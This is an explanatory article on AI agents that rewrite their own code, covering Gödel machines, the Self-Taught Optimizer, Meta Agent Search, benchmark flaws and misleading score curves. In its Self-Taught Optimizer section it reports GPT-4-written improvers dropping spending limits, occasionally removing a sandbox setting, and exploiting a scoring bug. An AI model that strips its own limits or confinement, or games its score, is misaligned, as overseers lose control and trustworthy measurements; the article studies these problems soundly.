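# Improvement curves of AI agents that rewrite their own code

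## Agents that rewrite their own code, and how to read their score curves

A self-rewriting agent is a program, built around a language model, that edits its own code over repeated rounds or has a copy or an ancestor of itself do the editing. The language model itself doesn't change. The edits are to everything around it, including the instructions it receives, the tools it can call, and the rules for choosing among its answers. After each round, a test script runs the new version on a set of tasks, usually programming tasks, and records the share it solves. An improvement curve plots this share for each round.

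Most published curves rise, but it is unclear for how long they can keep rising. An agent that gets better at programming might also get better at reprogramming itself, so gains could lead to further gains. In 1966, I. J. Good called the extreme case an "intelligence explosion". Another view is that the curve must eventually flatten, because better code can draw only so much ability out of a model that never changes. The plots alone rarely show which view is right, because a curve can rise when the agent hasn't improved, and can flatten when better code could still draw much more out of the model.

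### A model, a shell, a file editor and a loop

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into two parts, the model and the scaffold. A *frozen model* is one whose weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) do not change during a run. The *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness, is all the code around the model, including prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Changing the scaffold is faster and easier to undo than changing the weights, but the gains are less durable.

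The agent in *SWE-bench Verified*, a methodology page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models, is a simple example. Its prompt contains a bug report, the location of the code, a list of tools and a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The model replies with one action, such as a shell command that searches for a function name. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model might then open a file with the editor, change four lines, run some tests from the shell, read the error and try something else. The loop continues until the model submits its work or the budget runs out.

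All of that scaffold is text in ordinary files. When the agent works on its own directory instead of someone else's repository, adding a tool that shows only the requested lines of a file is a programming task like any other.

There is room for improvement in those files. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits, re-ran key models, and saw scores rise significantly with no change to any weights. Because all three changed together, the scaffold's share of the gain is unknown. Self-rewriting agents are meant to find such gains automatically, whereas human engineers found this one.

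A run starts from a *base agent*. A *meta agent* is an agent that writes or edits other agents. An *improver* is a more abstract version of a meta agent. It is a program that takes a program and a score function and returns a better program. Since an improver is a program, it can take itself as input.

### From proof to test

An agent that rewrites its own code needs a way to decide which edits to keep. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could modify, but Ren and colleagues recount that it relied heavily on its user to remove the unproductive ones. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) replaced the human judge with a requirement for a mathematical proof that an edit would be an improvement. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design, and nobody has built a full one.

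The machine's initial program has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver acts on the environment, and a proof searcher looks for worthwhile rewrites of the whole program, itself included. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function *u*. In the standard version *u* is the reward the machine can expect from the present time *t* to the end of its life *T*, given its internal state *s* and the state of the environment:

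u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

The searcher produces pairs, each a candidate rewrite and a proof about it. The machine executes the rewrite only when the proof establishes that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching).

The right-hand side, "go on searching", includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so proving the inequality also proves that waiting is no better than rewriting now. Schmidhuber derives from this that each rewrite is globally optimal relative to *u*, provided the axioms are consistent, so the machine cannot get stuck at a local optimum. It also does not need a second machine to improve the improver, because the proof already accounts for the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites.

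The machine's weakness is its reliance on proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine must therefore skip improvements that it cannot prove useful and, when time is limited, those whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, arguing that humans face the same limits.

For agents built on language models, the obstacle to proving that a change helps is more mundane. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that whether an extra tool for running tests helps a coding agent depends on the model's training and on the task, and that a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms about how billions of weights respond to a reworded prompt, and nobody has them.

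So current systems run the edited agent on a benchmark and look at the score. Schmidhuber had used a similar approach before the Gödel machine, a "success-story algorithm" that undid any self-modification that was not observed to speed up the learner's reward. A benchmark gives weaker assurance than a proof about the machine's whole future, because it tests the agent on perhaps 50 tasks, once, and luck affects the score. The approach also depends on an assumption, which Zhang and colleagues state, that a better score on coding tasks means a better ability to self-edit. This is plausible, since self-editing is a coding task, but repairing a bug in a web library and thinking up a better agent design are not obviously the same skill.

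### Who edits whom

In the simplest arrangement, a fixed meta agent writes all the other agents. In each round, it reads the earlier designs and their scores, writes a new agent, and has it tested. Meta Agent Search, an algorithm for the automated design of agents, works this way. Because the meta agent is fixed, producing a better agent in round 10 doesn't make it better at editing in round 11.

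Alternatively, the agent edits itself and the new version makes the next edit. This produces a single *lineage*, a chain of parents and children. If the agent builds a better file editor, it can use that editor to make the next change. Later versions also inherit damage, so an edit that breaks the file editor ends the run unless the researchers have kept an earlier version to restore.

The remaining arrangement keeps old versions in an *archive* and lets any of them become a parent again, so that the family tree branches, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A mediocre agent can then turn out to have an excellent grandchild. The cost is that the budget spreads over many branches, and that some rule has to pick the parents. (An archive can also serve merely as reading matter: a fixed meta agent may draw ideas from stored designs without any of them doing the editing.)

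An *iteration* is one round of editing and testing, while an agent's *generation* is the number of edits between it and the base agent. Eighty successful iterations in a single lineage produce an agent of generation 80, but in a branching archive the best agent after 80 iterations may be only a few edits from the base agent.

### Four lines on one plot

Suppose a small run with an archive goes as follows (the numbers are invented):

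| Iteration | Parent | Score of new agent | Best so far | Average of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (base agent) | 20% | 20% | 20.0% |
| 1 | agent 0 | 26% | 26% | 23.0% |
| 2 | agent 0 | 18% | 26% | 21.3% |
| 3 | agent 2 | 34% | 34% | 24.5% |
| 4 | agent 1 | 24% | 34% | 24.4% |
| 5 | agent 3 | 30% | 34% | 25.3% |

Papers usually show the *best-so-far curve* first. It cannot fall, so it is a poor way to detect harmful edits. Even if every edit after iteration 3 did harm, the curve would stay at 34%.

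The average score of all agents can fall, and it gives a better idea of what a typical edit does. But the average is higher when researchers discard agents that no longer run, as they often do, and when the search keeps returning to strong parents.

Another curve shows the score along one lineage. Agent 3 descends from the base agent through agent 2, so its lineage runs 20%, 18%, 34%. The dip matters because a search that only edited the best agent so far would have skipped agent 2 and missed agent 3. But researchers normally draw this curve after the run by tracing back from the winner, so it ends at a high score by construction.

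The fourth line is often missing. All the scores in the table come from the *search set*, the tasks whose results guide the search. *Held-out* tasks are ones the search never uses. An edit can raise the score on the search set without helping on other tasks, for instance by adding a prompt hint that happens to suit one project's test files, and only held-out tasks can show this. A *plateau* is a stretch of iterations in which further edits bring no gain on held-out tasks. A flat best-so-far curve on the search set is weaker evidence of a plateau, as simple arithmetic shows.

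### The best of 80 equal agents

Imagine 80 agents that are all equally good. Each truly solves 40% of tasks, and each takes a test of 50 tasks. Luck alone will scatter their scores. The standard error, the typical size of that scatter, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069,

or about 7 percentage points. Most agents will land between 33% and 47%. But a best-so-far curve reports the luckiest agent, and the highest of 80 such scores lies on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true value. That comes to 40 + 2.4 × 7, or roughly 57%. Nobody has improved anything, and the headline reads "from 40% to 57%".

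The curve's shape is as misleading as its height. Under the same assumptions, the expected best score is about 51% after 10 agents, 53% after 20, 55% after 40 and 57% after 80. The score rises quickly at first and then more slowly, just as it would if the agents were really improving with diminishing returns.

Luck can also create a false plateau. Suppose one agent scores 57% by luck, and a later edit produces an agent whose true solve rate is 50%, a large gain in true ability. On a 50-task test, the later agent has only about a one-in-six chance of scoring above 57%, so the best-so-far curve will probably stay flat despite the improvement.

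Both problems shrink with more tasks. On 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 points and the best of 80 equal agents should show about 48%. A cleaner remedy is to retest the winner on fresh tasks, where its expected score drops back to 40%. The example is something of a worst case, because in a real run all agents take the same test, and tasks that every agent always solves or always fails add no scatter. The 17 points are therefore a reason to check how many tasks each point on a curve is based on and whether anybody retested the winner, not an amount to subtract from every published gain.

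### What can flatten a curve

If the flattening is real, the frozen model is a likely cause. A scaffold can show the model the right lines of a file, let it try again, or have it check its own work, but it cannot supply an idea that the model never produces in any attempt. Once all the remaining failures are of that kind, edits to the scaffold stop helping. The model usually proposes those edits too, and it may run out of good ideas for its scaffold well before a better editor would. Running the same search with a stronger model can check for either limit, and using the stronger model only for the editing helps to separate them.

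The search rule can instead cause the plateau. A search that follows a single lineage may never recover from a bad edit, and one that always builds on the current best agent may keep producing variants of one decent design. Comparing two search rules with the same model, tasks and number of iterations can reveal this. If one levels off below the other by more than chance would explain, the lower plateau cannot be the model's ceiling.

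Cost also tends to keep runs short. Testing 80 agents on 50 tasks each takes 4,000 task attempts, and the editing costs extra. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* lists one pass of GPT-5, at its high setting, through the 225 problems of the Polyglot benchmark at $29.08, so 80 such passes would cost about $2,300. When useful edits are rare, a score that stays flat for the last 20 iterations may only mean that the run ended before the next useful edit.

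Finally, the benchmark may have few solvable tasks left. If a sixth of the tasks are broken, an agent at 80% can barely raise its score, however good its next edit is. This is a current problem for the benchmark that researchers in this field use most.

### SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot

SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a resolved issue (a bug report or a request for a change) with the code as it stood before the fix. The agent sees the issue text and the code, but not the tests that will grade its patch. A patch counts only if it passes all of these tests, including some that failed on the old code because of the issue and others that check that nothing else has broken.

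Many of the original tasks turned out to be vague or unfairly graded. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had software engineers review 1,699 of them in 2024, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set are not all measured the same way. Epoch AI runs 484 of the tasks, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch also blocks network access and deletes project history from after each issue, because an agent with a shell could otherwise look up the human fix.

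In the six months to February 2026, the best scores rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests too narrow to accept every correct patch. In one task from the Pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests that were too broad. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one problem with a function, but the tests check fixes for three.

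These were the hardest tasks, so the 59.4% can't be extrapolated to the other 362. Even so, it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, compared with the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had earlier estimated. An agent that knew nothing beyond the issue and the code would score at most about 84%. This limit hardly matters for a run that climbs from 20% to 50%, but it could fully explain a plateau in a run that starts at 75% with a recent model.

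OpenAI also complained that models had memorised some of the tasks. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce original fixes or the wording of problem statements for some of them. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. On one of these, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the issue did not require but that appeared in a later release of the Django web framework.

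Memorisation mainly raises the whole improvement curve, because a frozen model has memorised the same patches at iteration 0 as at iteration 80. It could also make the curve steeper if an edit to the agent, such as allowing more attempts per task, leads the model to reproduce memorised patches more often. That gain would vanish on unfamiliar code, but held-out tasks from the same benchmark would not reveal this, because the model may have seen those too.

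OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It is still in use, though. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 included a footnote about memorisation on the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and reported that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company withdrew its recommendation after finding about 30% of those tasks broken. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for not publishing the task-by-task labels from either audit. With those labels, researchers could drop the bad tasks and redraw the old curves for self-rewriting agents.

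Polyglot, the other common benchmark, comes from the developer of Aider, an open-source coding assistant. It has 225 exercises from the teaching site Exercism in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Most of the work is writing a solution from scratch in one file, with less searching through a large codebase than SWE-bench requires. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, the benchmark includes only problems that at most three of seven leading models could solve, to keep top scores between 5% and 50%. GPT-5 leads the table in LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot* with 88.0%, which leaves little room for improvement.

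Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because it is more niche than SWE-bench and so less likely to be included in the later stages of a model's training. That may be right, but the exercises all come from public repositories, and nobody seems to have given Polyglot an audit like the one that discredited SWE-bench Verified. Their scores also can't be compared directly with those on the public leaderboard, which, as Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains, allows two attempts and shows the model the test results after a failed first try. Zhang and colleagues allow one attempt and never show the agent the results.

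## The Self-Taught Optimizer: an improver applied to itself

According to its developers, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) was the first system in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the code that called it. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used small algorithmic puzzles that a computer can grade in seconds instead of software-engineering benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Single tasks from those benchmarks would have given noisy scores, and running whole benchmarks would have cost too much.

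### The improver and its score

STOP's scaffold is a single Python function, the improver *I*. It takes a score function *u*, a program *s* and a language model *L*, and returns a new program:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

Ideally, s′ scores much higher than s. The improver receives *u* both as code it can run and as a text description it can paste into a prompt.

A pair (u, s) is a task. To rate an improver, Zelikman and colleagues apply it to each task in a collection *D* and average the scores of the programs it returns. They call this average the *meta-utility*:

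û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Since û scores improvers, (û, I) is a task like any other, and STOP hands it to the improver itself:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

The old improver appears twice on the right-hand side, first as the program that runs and then as the text it edits. The researchers wrote only the first version, I_0, called the *seed improver*. It sends the model one batch of identical requests for a better program, scores the replies and returns the best one.

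Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, STOP assumes that skill at improving ordinary programs carries over to self-editing, and Zelikman and colleagues support this only with an intuition. In an appendix, they define a score that covers both skills, for a variant of the improver that needs no starting program. With probability λ, the program works on an ordinary task and receives the resulting score. Otherwise it works on itself, and the random choice is repeated for its successor. This recursive definition leads to 1/λ applications on average, or four if λ is 0.25. The score takes more computation to evaluate, and the experiments use the simpler û.

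### One round on a parity puzzle

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks some positions in a 10-bit string. The string's label is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A program receives 100 labelled strings, about 5% of them mislabelled, and must predict the labels of 20 new strings within a short time limit. Random guessing gets half of them right.

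In round 1, the seed improver prompts GPT-4 with its own source code and the description of û to get better versions of itself. Each reply is a candidate improver. To score a candidate, û gives it a weak program for the parity puzzle, which the candidate can call GPT-4 to improve. û then tests the resulting program on 20 new instances of the puzzle. It repeats this process five times, and the average result is the candidate's meta-utility. The seed returns the candidate with the highest meta-utility, which becomes I_1. In round 2, I_1 does the same with its own code.

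This nesting takes many calls to GPT-4. One printed version of the code allows up to 25 scored improvers, five trials for each and 25 GPT-4 replies per trial, for a total of 3,125 replies. That is close to the roughly 3,000 calls that Zelikman and colleagues report for each round of each run.

GPT-4 doesn't see the parity puzzle while it rewrites the improver. The description of û reveals only that the score is an average over some tasks, so the model cannot write parity tricks into the improver on purpose. Selection can still favour an improver that happens to suit parity. Zelikman and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of overfitting, for scores between 0 and 1. If ū(I) is the improver's expected score over all tasks of the same kind, then with probability at least 1 − δ, û(I) and ū(I) differ by less than

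ε = √[(l × ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n]

for every improver of up to *l* characters, where |Σ| is the size of the alphabet and *n* the number of tasks. For a program of 2,000 characters in a 128-character alphabet, with δ at 5%, ε drops below 1 only when there are more than about 9,700 tasks. The experiment had five, all copies of one task. The bound therefore guarantees nothing here, and the evidence against overfitting has to come from tests on new instances.

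### The GPT-4 curve

Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with GPT-4 and tested the improver from each round on 50 held-out instances of the puzzle. The seed improver scored 61%. The mean score across the five runs rose during the first three rounds, but the paper shows each round's value only on a chart.

The chart plots the current improver at each round, so it could have fallen, unlike a best-so-far curve. The mean rose, but a single run could get worse from one round to the next, because an improver may be better at improving parity programs but worse at rewriting itself, and because GPT-4's replies vary from call to call.

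The seed's 61% falls between two baselines. Chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, reached 57.7%. A greedy iterative improver, which keeps its best program and asks for a further improvement, reached 64.2%. The greedy improver is the more useful comparison for STOP because it is a simple loop that reached its score without rewriting any improver.

None of these scores is near the puzzle's limit. Ten bits allow only 1,024 possible rules, and a program can try them all in a fraction of a second. The right rule agrees with about 95 of the 100 training labels, whereas a wrong one agrees with about half, so exhaustive search should score close to 100%. The improver's job was to get GPT-4 to write such a program, or something nearly as good. A plateau at 70% would therefore have reflected a limit of the improver or the model, not the puzzle. But the scores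 rose over only three rounds, which is too few to show where the curve would have levelled off.

### Weaker models made themselves worse

The same procedure failed with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. Over 25 runs with each model, the average score fell as the rounds went on. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more.

GPT-3.5 had scored higher than GPT-4 with the seed improver, at 65% to 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's tendency to write elaborate solutions that ran out of time, such as a neural network trained for a thousand rounds. A model's score before self-editing was evidently a poor predictor of how the editing would go.

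The Self-Taught Optimizer paper describes two kinds of failure with GPT-3.5 that were not observed with GPT-4. In the first, GPT-3.5 proposed strategies that were harmless to the parity program but damaged the improver. One strategy replaced strings at random, with a small chance of changing each line. If that chance is 2% (an invented figure), a 5-line program stays unchanged 90% of the time, but a 50-line program only 36% of the time. Because the parity program was shorter than the improver, such a strategy could look acceptable under û and then ruin the next self-edit.

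The other failure ended all progress in a run. When most candidate improvers made programs worse, one that returned its input unchanged could score highest. Once selected, it returned its own code unchanged in every later round, so the curve stayed perfectly flat.

Performance with Mixtral declined more gradually, partly because many of its edits were trivial, such as improving documentation or rewording a prompt. Zelikman and colleagues doubted that STOP would work consistently with any open model then available, which fits the idea that the frozen model needs some minimum ability for self-improvement to work.

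### Does a better improver help elsewhere?

Tests on held-out parity instances could not show whether the improvers from the GPT-4 runs were good only at parity. Zelikman and colleagues therefore applied one of the better improvers, from round 4, to five other tasks without further changes. The table compares it with the seed improver on the same starting programs.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the round-4 improver |
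|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut (a weight, not a percentage) | 0 | 587.2 | 742.7 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The largest gain was on 3-SAT, where a program has 10 milliseconds to find true-or-false values for 50 variables that satisfy 200 conditions. The smallest was on quadratic assignment, the problem of placing facilities at suitable locations. GPT-4 had written a starting program for it that was already a sensible search method, so there was less to improve, whereas the starting program for parity without noise guessed at random.

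This comparison tests recursive improvement better than a rising curve does. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call for a *swap test*, which applies an earlier and a later improver to the same starting system with the same budget. Of the 26 studies in their survey that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 made such a comparison.

STOP's version covers a single improver, chosen because it did well, and the table gives no margins of error. The two improvers also use their allowances differently. The seed requests one batch of candidate programs, while the round-4 improver requests three, at three settings of the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's output is, and returns the best program from all three. Part of the gain may come from testing up to three times as many programs. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing such systems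 with plain repeated sampling at equal cost, and a seed improver that drew three batches would have been the obvious control.

Another line in the round-4 improver recalculates the temperatures from the scores. It has no effect, because the loop has already fixed the temperatures it will use. The model wrote the line, which passed the tests.

### What GPT-4 proposed

Most of GPT-4's proposals adapted standard search methods to improving code. The most common was beam search, which keeps the few best programs so far, generates variations on each, and again keeps the best few.

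Genetic algorithms were nearly as popular. They combine pairs of programs and make small random changes in the hope of a better offspring. Many of GPT-4's versions changed random characters or glued together halves of two programs, which almost never produces working code. The sensible ones had the language model do the combining and changing. (A related "local search" tried swapping round brackets for square ones.)

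Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse program so that the search can leave a dead end, and it does this less often as the search goes on. Other proposals treated the search as a *bandit* problem, in which the improver must divide a limited number of attempts between options that have worked well and options it has barely tried.

GPT-4 also proposed improving a program one function at a time. Suppose a program has five independent parts, and each attempt gets each part right half the time. Five attempts at the whole program have about a 15% chance of producing a fully correct version. If the improver can identify the working parts and combine them, five attempts at each part produce a fully correct program about 85% of the time.

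Zelikman and colleagues note that this version of GPT-4 was trained on data only up to 2021, before researchers published similar scaffolds such as Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning at once. The underlying methods are textbook material, and they don't claim that the model invented them. GPT-4 recognised that the methods applied to code that calls a language model, and it could often implement them. Not every proposal survived selection, so the list is a better guide to the model's ideas than to why scores rose.

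### An improver after ten rounds

Zelikman and colleagues print one improver from the tenth round in full. It stores the three best programs found so far. The temperature starts high and falls as the budget of calls runs down. Each request initially has a 10% chance of being an "exploration" request, which uses double the current temperature. The improver later adjusts this chance according to which kind of request has produced more improvements. Stored programs with higher scores get more requests. The search ends when the calls run out or after three failures in a row.

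The printed code samples repeatedly from one fixed prompt, with a varying temperature and a stopping rule. It fills in that prompt with the original program before the loop starts. Stored programs never enter a prompt, so GPT-4 never refines them, even though the algorithm appears designed to balance new ideas against the refinement of good ones. The stored programs only affect how many requests the improver sends and what counts as progress. The code also divides by the number of improvements found so far when it updates ε, so it would crash if its first attempts produced none.

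Comments and function names in generated code may misdescribe the discovered design, because a program can score well even when its most impressive-looking feature isn't connected to the rest of the code.

The history of this improver also suggests shrinking returns. Its first change made the temperature depend on the remaining calls, and the next added early stopping and a varying number of requests. Exploration appeared only in the seventh round, and the counter that adjusts ε in the eighth. Zelikman and colleagues saw the edits become smaller and less inventive across their runs. Later rounds mostly kept the central idea and added refinements such as caching, despite the instruction in the seed's prompt to produce something novel. The late appearance of exploration was an exception to this trend. The researchers did not measure how much each edit added to the score, so the smaller edits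 only hint at a coming plateau.

### An accuracy above 1,000%

STOP also had the problem that a search will exploit whatever the score function rewards. The first version of the parity score divided the number of predictions that matched the correct labels by the number of test strings. Some generated code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which pushed the reported accuracy above 1,000%.

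If a program returns its 20 predictions as a column instead of a flat list, NumPy, the Python library behind the calculation, compares every prediction with every label, making 400 comparisons. Even with random guesses, about 200 match, and dividing 200 by 20 gives 10, or 1,000%. The printed version of the scoring code flattens both arrays first, which prevents this error. An accuracy of 1,000% is obviously wrong, but a similar bug that turned 60% into 75% would have looked like a successful round.

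Spending limits caused a less visible version of the same problem. At first, the seed's prompt stated limits on the number of calls. GPT-4 often dropped those lines from later versions as a "simplification", and when nothing else enforced the limits, improvers that exceeded them scored higher and were selected. A curve from such a run would rise because each round used more calls. In rare cases, GPT-4's rewrites also removed a setting meant to confine the code they ran.

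### A result from 2023

Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than the ones experts wrote by hand at the time. They presented the work as a proof of concept, and it remains one, because nobody appears to have published a rerun with a model from 2025 or 2026. They also warned that a closed model can become unavailable, which would make it impossible to repeat the work exactly with the GPT-4 version they used.

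Repeating the experiment with a current model and no other changes would probably be uninformative. The model would likely write the exhaustive search for the parity puzzle at the first request, leaving the improver nothing to add. A useful repetition would need harder tasks, more rounds, and a control that uses the same number of calls for plain sampling.

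## Automated Design of Agentic Systems: a fixed meta agent with a growing archive

The Self-Taught Optimizer rewrote its own improver, but only on small puzzles. A year later, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced Meta Agent Search, in which a meta agent writes other agents for harder tasks, taken from established tests of mathematics, reading and science. The algorithm is not recursive, because the meta agent stays the same throughout the search.

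### One function per agent

An agent in this search is a single Python function called `forward`, which takes a question and returns an answer. Hu and colleagues supply a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles the calls to the language model, so the meta agent only has to write the function. The function sets how often to call the model, what prompt and role (such as "Physics Expert") to give it, how random its output should be, and how to process the replies in ordinary code.

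Most earlier methods tuned the wording of prompts or rewired a fixed set of components. "Automated Design of Agentic Systems" searches over agents written in Python. Python can express any computation, so the search could in principle reach any agent, but it only covers the agents that the meta agent's model proposes in 25 or 30 attempts.

The archive starts with hand-made designs, stored as code together with their scores. For the first experiment there were five, namely plain chain of thought and four more elaborate designs:

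- Self-consistency samples five chain-of-thought answers and combines them, for instance by majority vote.
- Self-Refine lets the model criticise and revise its answer up to five times.
- LLM Debate has several copies of the model argue in different roles.
- Quality-Diversity collects deliberately different answers and combines them.

Each iteration begins with a prompt that contains the framework, a list of common coding mistakes and the whole archive. The prompt also includes a request for an "interestingly new" agent and a suggestion to borrow from the academic literature. The meta agent outputs some reasoning, a name and the code.

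The meta agent then reviews its proposal in two reflection passes. In the first, it compares the proposal with the archive, replaces it if it isn't novel enough, and looks for errors and improvements. In the second, it checks the code again against the list of mistakes. The search script then runs the new agent on the search set. If the agent crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and tries to repair the code, up to five times. The script then adds the agent and its score to the archive.

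The search does not select parents or discard weak designs. Scores are the meta agent's only evidence about what works. It receives no logs of how an agent failed, which Hu and colleagues name as a weakness.

The archive that the meta agent reads grows with each iteration, but the agent's weights, its instructions and the search script don't change. To search in a new domain, people edit the script by hand, following instructions released with the code. The discovered agents answer questions but don't design other agents, so the loop is not fully self-referential. Hu and colleagues left improving the meta agent to future work. Gödel Agent's developers later compared their system with Meta Agent Search, and one ablation of the Darwin Gödel Machine imitates the fixed meta agent in Meta Agent Search.

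### Twenty-five iterations on grid puzzles

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. Hu and colleagues used easy puzzles with grids of at most 5 × 5 cells. Their agents wrote the rule as a Python program and could test it on the example pairs before submitting it.

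GPT-4o designed agents over 25 iterations, and the agents ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The search set had 20 puzzles and the held-out set had 60, and each agent attempted every puzzle five times. The best agent GPT-4o designed solved 13.7 ± 3.9% of the held-out puzzles, compared with 8.0 ± 3.2% for self-consistency, the best hand-made agent.

That is 41 successes against 24, over 300 attempts each, and the margins of error overlap. Hu and colleagues scored every new agent on the held-out puzzles and appear to have picked the winner by that score, which favours lucky agents. But luck in the model's answers probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because if all 25 agents had truly solved 8%, the luckiest would be expected to score about 11%.

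A bigger problem for the comparison is the unequal number of model calls. The winning agent can query GPT-3.5 up to 41 times per puzzle, by a count of the calls in its printed code, while self-consistency makes five or six calls and Self-Refine at most about 11. Hu and colleagues did not test self-consistency with 40 samples, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the design and how much from the extra calls.

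### From iteration 3 to the winner

The chart in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* marks when the important ideas appeared. The first new agents planned a high-level strategy before working out details. In iteration 3, the meta agent wrote an agent that generates several answers, refines each, and combines the best, and later designs tended to keep this pattern. The meta agent then added a memory that allowed more refinement, scaled up the same idea, and finally produced the best agent, which has several critics.

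Hu and colleagues trace the critics to three earlier designs. Iteration 5 introduced varied feedback, iteration 11 added experts who each judge one trait, such as simplicity, and iteration 12 simulated a human reviewer. None of these ideas produced a high score immediately. Hu and colleagues call them stepping stones and compare their combination to crossover in evolution. But they reconstructed this history from the archive, and finding an idea in an earlier agent doesn't prove that the later one needed it, since GPT-4's training data already included critics and committees.

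The winner, which the meta agent named "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent", writes five candidate programs and keeps those that solve at least one example pair. A simulated human and three simulated experts (on efficiency, readability and simplicity) comment on each program, and the model then revises each one three times. In a last call, the model receives the three programs that solve the most examples and writes the final version.

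To avoid redundancy, the printed code splits the experts' feedback into single words and puts the words into a Python set, which removes duplicates but doesn't preserve order. It then joins the words back together, so GPT-3.5 receives a jumble instead of sentences. The loop also accepts any revision that solves at least one example, even if the previous version solved all of them. As with the Self-Taught Optimizer's later improvers, the comments in the code describe a better design than the one that runs.

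A blogger wonders in *Review Automated Design of Agentic Systems* how advice on readability could help, since ARC only checks the output grid. The blogger would like to see the experts removed one at a time, a test Hu and colleagues did not run. Given the scrambled comments, it seems quite possible that most of the gain comes from drawing five candidates, filtering them and trying again.

### Large gains in two domains, small ones in two others

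Hu and colleagues then ran a separate 30-iteration search in each of four domains, with the same two models. DROP tests reading comprehension and uses an F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. MGSM has school math problems in several languages. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and GPQA asks graduate-level science questions. Each domain had 128 questions in the search set and 800 in the held-out set, except GPQA, which had 32 and 166.

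| Held-out score | Best hand-made agent | Prompt optimisation | Meta Agent Search | Same search, empty archive at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP, F1) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 39.0% | 30.6% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 65.9% | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Science (GPQA) | 31.6% | 32.9% | 34.6% | 32.7% |

The gains on DROP (reading) and MGSM (mathematics) are far larger than the margins of error, which are about 1 point for DROP and 3.5 for MGSM. The gains on MMLU and GPQA are 3 to 4 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points.

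Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge that many MMLU and GPQA questions require, and that no scaffold can make up for this. For example, one MMLU question is which constellation forms a bright W in the northern sky. Debating with itself won't help an agent without web access if the model hasn't learned that the answer is Cassiopeia. Errors in reading and mathematics are more often slips, which a second look can catch.

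This is a specific version of the claim that the frozen model sets the upper limit on performance, and it fits the pattern of the four results. It remains a hypothesis because Hu and colleagues did not repeat the MMLU and GPQA searches with a more knowledgeable model to see whether the gains grew.

The last column is harder to explain. In three domains, the search did better, sometimes only slightly, when it started from hand-made agents. In mathematics it did 14 points better without them, a difference as large as its lead over the best hand-made agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the search produced more varied designs because it had no ready-made patterns to follow. The difference could also be due to chance. Their margins of error cover only the testing of a finished agent, and they don't report how much the result changes when the whole search is run again.

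### Moving the agents to other tasks

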